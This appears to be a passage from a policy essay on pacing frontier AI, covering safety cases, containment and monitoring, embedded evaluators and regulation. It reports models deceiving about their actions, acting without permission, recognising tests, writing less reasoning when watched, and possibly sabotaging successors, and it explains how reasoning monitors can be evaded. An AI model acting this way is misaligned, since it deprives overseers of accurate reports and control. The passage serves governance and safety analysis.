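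The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that engineers did not design and may not expect. It does not claim that its documents are as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

A safety case for training would have to cover how the developer trains the model to be aligned, contains it, and monitors it. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. For alignment, the developer uses AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty training tasks that would let a model earn its reward by cheating. For containment, it secures both the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model runs) and the computers that host it, then keeps testing them by trying to break out. For monitoring, it needs a system that misses few cases of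 known kinds of misbehavior. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit, the training run pauses automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the company would test its containment with partly trained versions of the models it wants to contain, and record agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter afterward. The second precaution matters because a model that can escape may also be able to hide what it did.

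OpenAI also describes how people should argue over the case. According to Bu, a colleague writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and separately estimates the risk. The training team must answer the report, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once. After a serious incident, researchers should rerun parts of the training with changes to find out what caused the misbehavior, rather than only fixing the weakness that allowed it.

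These rules cover reinforcement learning but not what happens to the model afterward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) fills part of the gap. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it trains frontier models with no live internet access and depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. The model has wider access when employees start using it for practical work, and later when customers do, and its alignment then matters more.

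A developer needs different kinds of safety evidence at different stages. Before training, it can rely largely on evidence that its sandbox will contain the model. By release, it has to show that the model behaves well without a sandbox, which is much harder.

Two delays at OpenAI in 2026 suggest what happens when the evidence is missing. In August, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after that pause, while staff used smaller runs to test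 the safeguards and collect "more evidence of alignment". The second delay came close to the safety benchmark in practice, since its length depended on results rather than a date.

In the other case, OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, for example about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so the failed tests set the project back to an earlier stage but didn't end it.

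This kind of caution takes resources, but some of it takes fewer than one might expect. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false. In August, delays were a bigger burden than the added computing power, because many projects had to wait for engineers to rebuild their environments.

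### From one company's delay to common limits

A company can slow down alone only for as long as it can tolerate falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" when the company starts out ahead. It doesn't require anyone else's agreement, but the size of the lead limits how long the company can slow down, and the strategy may encourage every company to race for a lead it can burn later.

Anthropic provided a small example when it put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company used the delay to work on the model's alignment and on the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Amodei described the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as one of the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He also proposed legislation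 that would let the government block a model that was too dangerous for its safeguards.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. It adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the October filing for its stock market listing, where the stated purpose was to protect the weights from theft. That is a safety measure, since a developer can't control a stolen model. But theft is a different problem from misalignment, and it isn't clear how much of the six weeks went to alignment. The post accepts that the company probably did move the date, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Even so, six weeks is much shorter than an extra year or two.

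Longer delays would need rivals to slow down as well. Carlsmith thinks people may be too gloomy when they call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You'd want to rush if the rival were rushing. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the chance of extinction by 40 percentage points, and whatever you gain from winning may not be worth that. If it isn't, each side wants to do what the other does, so both could settle on going slowly if each believed the other would. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will still rush.

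Lifland and colleagues want pacing in order to minimize existential risk. In their plan *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries coordinate before the United States adopts serious regulation of its own, but they now suggest that it may be good to start with domestic rules as an easier first step. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about regulation within a country than between countries, because a national government can already impose rules on all its companies at once.

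In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that developers must scale up their systems only as fast as their confidence in safety allows. He wants companies' voluntary commitments to grow into "widely mandated safety bars", which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until such bars exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

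His essay of November 22 made the idea more concrete by proposing a first limit that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached an agreed milestone, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a similar plan. They warned that even a system built to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They proposed that the first threshold test whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They also said that common standards would keep a cautious company from losing ground to rivals, as OpenAI had when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

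The limit needs a measure of capability, and Pachocki suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, its logarithm is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities. The middle column below converts them into the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean), on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

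| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | More than 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown; OpenAI expects further new abilities |

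Small improvements in prediction have accompanied very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. This uncertainty is a reason to set a limit in advance instead of waiting for a dangerous ability to appear, but it also means nobody can say what the right limit is.

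Perplexity also measures only pretraining, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, even though training after pretraining had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which would help.

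More fundamentally, perplexity can't show whether a model is aligned. Developers can use it to decide when to stop and produce evidence, but not to judge whether the evidence is good enough to continue. That judgment depends on the other half of Pachocki's proposal, the milestone in monitoring, which is much less precise. His example is a successor to current methods of reading a model's reasoning.

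### How far AI can speed up alignment research

If AI could do alignment research quickly enough, the pause required before each limit might be short. OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher partly for this purpose, and Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. He cites training on human feedback, which shaped the first AI assistants, and monitoring models' reasoning, which became possible only once they reasoned in writing. He also doubts that people will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learn to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

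This is an argument against stopping AI research altogether, since a complete halt could also deprive alignment researchers of tools they need. However, according to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but not enough to match how much it could accelerate pretraining. He thinks many basic advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027.

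His remarks on measurement suggest a reason for this. Current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. An AI agent working on pretraining can check whether perplexity fell, but one working on alignment has no comparable number, and if it optimizes a poor substitute, it may produce models that only look aligned. Mathematical ability is also easier to measure than alignment, so the rapid progress of OpenAI's models in mathematics is weak evidence that automated alignment research will go equally well.

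Developers would also have to trust the automated researchers. A misaligned model that works on alignment could hide flaws in its successor or do poor work that looks good. Carlsmith therefore wants researchers to put serious effort into making automated alignment researchers safe. Developers would need some of the evidence that the benchmark requires before they get the speedup that is supposed to make that evidence easier to produce.

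Any restraint has to limit capability research without depriving alignment research of the strong models and computing power it also needs. OpenAI faced a small version of this problem in August. After pausing many kinds of work, it chose to move safety and alignment projects into its newly secured environments first.

A government could make that preference permanent by requiring developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. Such a rule would speed up alignment relative to capability without stopping either, and inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could judge the quality of the research. But the rule would measure effort rather than results, and it would need a definition of safety work that companies could not stretch. Training on human feedback makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell, so a company could count much of its ordinary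 product development toward the quota. It could also count monitoring, to which OpenAI devotes the 20%, though monitoring may prevent harm without teaching anyone how to align the next model.

### Evidence that is getting harder to read

The benchmark can work only if tests distinguish an aligned model from one that merely behaves well during the tests. Pachocki explains why this is difficult by separating goal alignment, whether a model tries to do the task it was given, from value alignment, whether it holds on to good principles in unfamiliar situations or when its instructions conflict. Value alignment matters most in the long run, and a test can cover only a few of the situations a model will meet.

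Both of the main training methods he describes can fail in this way. Developers can reward good behavior directly, which works well on average but depends on training having covered the right cases. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but acted against values they had learned elsewhere. Developers can also build on decent patterns of thought that a model picks up from human writing. But enough training on very hard goals can teach the model to distort those patterns to justify whatever achieves the goal.

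Because OpenAI can't be sure of its training, it has relied on reading its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. The company rewards the outcome and avoids rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself. Training then gives a model no direct incentive to leave a plan to cheat out of its reasoning. If developers punished bad thoughts, models might stop writing them down but still act on them. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep the reasoning hidden from the automated graders.

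Pachocki reports that monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable for the Astra class of models, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He thinks researchers may be able to fix some of this, for instance by training monitors that use a model's internal activity as well as its words. For now, he expects lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

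Models' growing ability to recognize tests adds to the difficulty. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects current alignment audits to become less effective as models become more aware of being evaluated or trained. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognize a test and set a level at which the run cannot proceed. That is sensible, but the easiest way to detect this recognition is to read the model's reasoning. A model that recognized the test without writing that it had would pass both the alignment test and the check on the test's validity.

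Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and he credits research that took OpenAI a long time. He may well be right, but OpenAI's best method for checking alignment was weakening at the same time, and anyone outside the company would find it hard to tell whether the model had become better aligned or just better at tests.

Failed tests are still informative. Engineers testing GPT-6.1 Astra caught it misleading users and overstepping its authority, which isn't reassuring even if the model recognized the tests. The safety benchmark is therefore more useful for stopping a model than for clearing one. If monitoring keeps getting weaker, a developer that applies the benchmark strictly will have to wait longer and longer between models, until the policy is hard to distinguish from a halt, while one that applies it loosely will accept weaker evidence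 each time.

Someone has to decide which of these happens. OpenAI's guidelines give senior employees a veto, though internal oversight bodies and auditors would have access to the safety case. Anthropic decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to begin training. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice this. Mowshowitz finds the companies' published risk reports valuable and often embarrassing to them, but he doubts that anyone could write requirements for a report that a determined company couldn't game.

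Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that the developer met clear safety standards. That party would need people who can tell a good safety case from a bad one, enough access to check the case, and the power to refuse certification. Setting the pace by alignment research alone would therefore still require institutions that can do this work.

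## How institutions shape oversight and deployment decisions

The first reply to the critics also depends on capable institutions. Unless a misaligned model has already escaped, it can do harm only while people train or use it, and people can stop. For that to happen, a test has to reveal the misalignment, someone has to see the result, someone has to have the authority to stop the model, and that person has to use the authority. If any of these steps fails, the test doesn't change what the developer does.

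Some invented numbers show how much the later steps matter. Suppose tests catch half of all dangerously misaligned models, and each of the three steps after the test works 80% of the time. The chain then stops about a quarter of the dangerous models (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26). Perfecting either the tests or the institutions, while leaving the other unchanged, would raise that to about half. In reality the steps aren't independent, because executives find an ambiguous result easier to ignore than a clear one. Weak tests therefore make the later steps less reliable too, which supports the critics' argument.

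### From a test result to a decision

Finding misalignment depends mostly on technical knowledge, and a law would not have made the safety tests of OpenAI's Astra more revealing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning once told that someone was reading it.

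Institutions influence when people test a model and how much they examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for covert subversion of their developers, argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also interfere with the training of its successor while the company is still using it internally. Tests of the model alone also leave out the controls around it, so they can't show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

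Learning of a result depends mainly on access, which companies can grant or refuse. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Learning of a result also takes technical skill, because people with access must be able to interpret what they see.

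Authority to stop a model comes from company rules or from law. Today it sits mostly with company executives, such as the OpenAI leaders who can each veto a training run. Whether they use it depends a good deal on money and rivals. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI before the release of Astra that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, although its executives had the power to wait. Under the safety benchmark, an inconclusive test is a reason to wait, so OpenAI was in effect using a weaker rule, though it could answer that an inconclusive test isn't a finding of misalignment.

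### Outsiders inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would too.

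Anthropic began giving METR, an AI evaluator, employee-level access on October 15, 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic redacted and whether it thinks the redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less access. Some can still publish freely, while others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish them.

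Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants outside evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions, and it aims for them to understand its systems as well as it does. But if Anthropic doesn't know whether a model is aligned, sharing everything it knows won't settle the question for evaluators. They may still look in places the staff haven't, and they have less reason to explain away what they find.

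OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that the company signed on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
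- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are well chosen, because a safety case for the model would be seriously weakened if any of them were false. METR, meanwhile, will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

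The limits on what Apollo can publish matter as much as its access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells an assessor that a team skipped a safety check, the assessor has a lead but can't yet report it as a finding. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

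Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily and thinks it chose good partners, but he also thinks the effort falls well short of what Altman promised. In his later response to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz writes that labs in general aren't providing full employee-like access, partly because even a company with nothing to hide about safety has intellectual property to protect. Good intentions won't remove that obstacle, but a law could, by requiring companies to disclose information to evaluators and making it a crime for evaluators to leak it, as some countries already do for bank inspectors.

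Another difficulty is the small number of evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He notes that large banks have resident teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. Six researchers who have to read everything the company's staff produce, and also design their own tests, will leave things unread. He would still rather have them than not, and he suggests watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

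Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that, beyond access and staffing, evaluations may achieve little unless their findings influence actual decisions. Evaluators' main power at the moment is to publish. An earlier review by METR (2026) suggests that this can involve an outside reviewer closely in what a company tells the public. METR examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on models automating research and development, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Influencing what the company does with the model is a separate matter, and this review came out in May, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already in use.

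### What two companies did with their own authority

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Senator Sanders quoted that promise in an August 2026 letter to the heads of three AI companies (reproduced by Mowshowitz), along with similar promises that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise in Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. That version relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps instead, and no longer commits the company to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

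The old pledge settled the last step of the chain in advance. If the company found its safeguards inadequate, executives were supposed to stop, whatever their rivals were doing. The new policy leaves the decision open until they know how far behind the rivals are. A company can therefore have good tests, honest staff and clear authority, and still go ahead with a model it considers too dangerous because it thinks someone else will build one anyway.

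In a 2025 discussion on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, one contributor thought Anthropic's policy was mostly toothless, and expected the criteria on a subjective matter such as a safety case for misalignment to be whatever Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan found reasonable. The events of 2026 partly support this view. In February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model for at least six weeks without having promised to do so. Its leaders' judgment seems to have mattered more than the written rule. In November that judgment favored caution, but nobody outside the company could have insisted on the delay.

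OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests caught the model misbehaving and the safety staff knew about it. No law required the company to do this, so the case is evidence against the claim that companies will never stop a model without a regulator.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor was a fairly easy case, though. Tests could detect the model's misbehavior, and customers don't want an agent that misreports what it has done, so caution and commercial interest both favored shelving it. The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November 19 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), less than eight weeks after the news that its predecessor had been shelved. The November 16 agreements with outside assessors probably came too late to influence that release much, so the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's own judgment that the new model was better.

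The decision is harder when a model would sell well, passes most of its tests, and worries only the people who know it best, while a competitor is about to release something similar. The original Astra came closer to this case, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI's rules also allow for competition. According to 80,000 Hours, the company changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies' caution therefore depends partly on what other companies do. A legal requirement binding all of them would remove that excuse, at least within one country, and this is the best argument for involving governments in the last step.

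### What governments can do now

The available powers vary a great deal.

| Measure | From | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 (enforcement) | The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines | Mainly concerns models that companies place on the EU market |
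| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 29, 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, or face penalties | Developers don't need approval before release |
| Illinois' frontier AI law | 2028 (audits) | Developers must undergo outside audits | An audit does not by itself stop a model |

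The EU has the strongest of these powers, since the Commission can examine a model and order a company to withdraw it. But its rules center on the European market, so officials have much less power over a model that a company in California trains and uses only internally. They would need that power in a case like the Hugging Face attack. New York's law will help mainly with the second step of the chain, because it brings information to people outside the company. The Illinois audits should do more, but 2028 is a long way off when companies release new frontier models every few months.

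The Accord covers most of the leading American developers. Within days of the Accord, President Trump chose Jay Clayton as AI czar to lead a new task force. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz calls him an excellent pick, given the alternatives. A capable official with a task force adds institutional capacity, even if the Accord gives him nothing to enforce.

Amodei's November outline would fill the largest gap in the table because it would let officials block a model's training as well as its deployment, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports. It was still only an outline at the end of November. In the same essay, Amodei opposed any broad federal law that would stop states from making their own rules for frontier AI. New York's and Illinois's laws would achieve little if Congress overrode them before they took full effect. Mowshowitz would let Congress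 override the states on deepfakes and content labels but hardly at all on frontier safety.

The American government has also shown that it can stop a model without a law written for the purpose. In early summer 2026, it had Anthropic's Claude Fable taken down for a few weeks. Mowshowitz, in *AI #175*, calls the episode a fiasco and says it set a precedent for using export controls on models, or ordering them offline at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. He adds that the government's reaction led to some counterproductive restrictions. If he is right about the misunderstanding, officials used their authority before establishing what was wrong with the model. A government that acts without that knowledge may stop safe models and fail to stop dangerous ones.

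### Audits without force

Mowshowitz agrees with much of Amodei's outline but doubts that its first two parts, risk reports and outside tests, would compel anyone to do anything. The leading labs already test their models and let others test them, and the difficulty is what happens after the tests. He also worries that companies will game the reports, and Anthropic's conduct gives this worry some support. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, while the one it takes seriously is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies that oppose such laws are unlikely to do better if a company that wants them treats compliance as a separate exercise.

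A report can matter even if nobody can act on it directly, because legislators, journalists and courts can all use the embarrassing facts that Mowshowitz finds in the companies' risk reports. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. If an audit warned of a fault and the company ignored it, a lawsuit would be much easier to win. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

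The other way to address audits' lack of force is to attach a consequence to them, as Carlsmith's certification rule would. The auditor's doubts would then delay a training run even if executives disagreed. But the decision would depend much more on the auditor's judgment, and companies would have a stronger incentive to influence the auditor.

### How much time and effort alignment gets

Defenders also argue that institutions help determine how much alignment research happens. This addresses the critics' objection that society's adaptation is the wrong bottleneck to focus on.

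In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research sorts plans by how much political will they need. Plan A needs enough for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the AI race, which might spread the development of very powerful AI over about ten years while countries invest heavily in safety. In Plan B, the US government makes extending American companies' lead a top national security priority, which gives developers one to three years to work on misalignment. Plan C needs no serious help from government. The leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and is willing to spend much of that lead on safety. In Plan D, even the leading company doesn't take misalignment very seriously in practice, but ten to thirty people there do, and they have about 3% of its computing power to work with.

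Alignment science could be equally advanced at the start of all four plans, but the time researchers then have, from a few spare months to ten years, depends on governments and companies. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks could prove shorter than the smallest lead in Plan C. The extra year or two that Amodei wants belongs in Plan B, and it's hard to see how a company could produce it alone. He says in his November essay that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

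Political will differs from institutional capacity. A government frightened by a disaster might gain the will to act overnight, and in Plan B it may not even be worried about misalignment. But will without capacity leads to something like the Fable episode. An international agreement needs inspectors, and a government that wants to use a lead for safety work has to know which work to fund.

Drake Thomas has a useful list of what people might do with the time gained by slower AI development. He puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, though he warns that this number is very rough. His technical items include interpretability research, a far better science of how AI behavior develops, and ambitious alignment projects that use large amounts of AI labor. His institutional items include well-practiced outside auditors, governance mechanisms for superintelligence,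 and better preparation for biological threats. One item is both technical and institutional: in-depth investigations of individual cases of AI misbehavior, with outside auditors taking part.

Auditors need experience, which a government can't provide as quickly as it can provide money. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude and described that work as informal pilots. METR now has six people inside Anthropic and is beginning work on OpenAI's largest training run. If a law had required expert auditors when METR wrote that statement, hardly anyone could have done the job. A slower pace gives auditors more practice with each generation of models, so giving institutions time can reduce misalignment risk even if it produces no new alignment technique.

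Companies also decide how to divide their staff. La Nación reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and that it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Moving people this way slows capability work and speeds up safety work. It isn't clear how many of the employees who moved work on alignment rather than security.

All this supports giving society time to learn to govern AI, rather than time to absorb change, but only if people use that time for the kinds of things on Thomas's list.

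### Who should set the pace

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Samuel Hammond proposes starting with an industry consortium under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows companies to cooperate with some protection from antitrust law. The members would share safety practices, pay for an independent body to test models and monitor internal deployment, and follow an agreed procedure for coordinated delays. He chose a consortium because he thinks there is little time, and it could start sooner than a new agency.

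Dave Karpf thinks letting the industry regulate itself is the fundamental mistake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's September proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

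Karpf's argument is partly about pay. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If the company's investors in effect pay evaluators similar salaries, he argues, the evaluators aren't independent, and if evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic staff, they will eventually apply for jobs there. METR states that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. This policy addresses the concern about who pays evaluators, but they could still leave for jobs at Anthropic, and the company could still withdraw METR's access.

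Other evaluators have closer ties to the labs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, though the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. That seems a reasonable minimum standard, which the Accenture arrangement doesn't meet.

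Amodei has since moved some way toward Karpf. In his November outline, he proposes making embedded evaluators a legal requirement and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf also objects to companies shaping the rules that bind them, and he gained some evidence for this in October, when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been taking around Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a mild version. Karpf would rather see existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, use their current powers, and the commission has opened an investigation of the AI labs.

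Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues from the opposite political direction that the regulator is the weak point. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan website, he says that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. This second complaint is close to Karpf's, though the two men want very different things.

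Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. This is true of mistaken delays, since one stubborn agency could hold up a harmless model for a long time, but less true of mistaken approvals. A regulator's permission doesn't oblige a developer to go ahead, so company staff can still veto a run and evaluators can still publish their doubts. They might stop doing so once the regulator approves a run, which is the false reassurance that critics fear. A law could reduce this risk by keeping developers liable after approval, as Amodei proposes.

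The most serious counterargument is that a regulator might have to certify models that nobody understands. An outsider can check whether monitors covered every use of a model or whether engineers answered an alert in time, and a company that fails such checks should not train anything more powerful. But a company could pass them all with a misaligned model. Paying officials more or giving them more access would not change this if the developers themselves can't interpret the evidence.

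When no one can yet show whether a model is safe, the regulator's decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If officials must show that the model is dangerous before they can block it, the developer can deploy it, whereas a rule requiring the developer to show that it is safe enough would keep it from being deployed. A legislature can choose between these rules without knowing how to align a model. But the second rule would still need officials willing to refuse approval for as long as the evidence was missing, even if a rival country's model was already on sale.

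## How institutions detect and contain AI systems that escape control

A regulator that has to certify models nobody fully understands will sometimes approve a misaligned one. A company can also lose control of a model during training or testing, before any regulator has seen it. The second reply to the critics is that people may still be able to notice what such a model is doing, stop it, and repair the damage. If they can, a country with institutions that do this well is safer than one without them, even though its models are no better aligned.

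The response has six stages, and people can get through each of them quickly only if they prepared before the event.

| Stage | What people have to do | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that something is wrong | Monitoring of the places where models run and of the systems they might attack |
| Attribution | Establish which model did it and who runs it | Logs that link each action to a particular run, and contacts between companies |
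| Notification | Tell the victims and any authority that can help | A deadline, and an address that somebody reads day and night |
| Containment | Stop the model and close its ways out | A person with authority to stop it, a tool that does so, and a list of every copy |
| Recovery | Repair systems and remove what the model left behind | Backups, and a rule for when work may restart |
| Learning | Find out why it happened and change something | Preserved records, and investigators who can see them |

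Institutions can prepare to detect and contain escaped AI systems without knowing how to align a model, so this preparation is a natural use of any time that slower AI development gives society.

### Three degrees of lost control

How much a response can achieve depends on how far control has slipped. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, distinguish three levels:

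- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when humanity dies out.

One proposal puts the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, the inflation-adjusted value of a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events.

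Good responders can do a lot about a deviation. They could matter even more in a bounded loss of control, where each day of delay might be very harmful. They can do little or nothing after a strict loss of control, so they can help only by stopping a lesser failure from becoming one.

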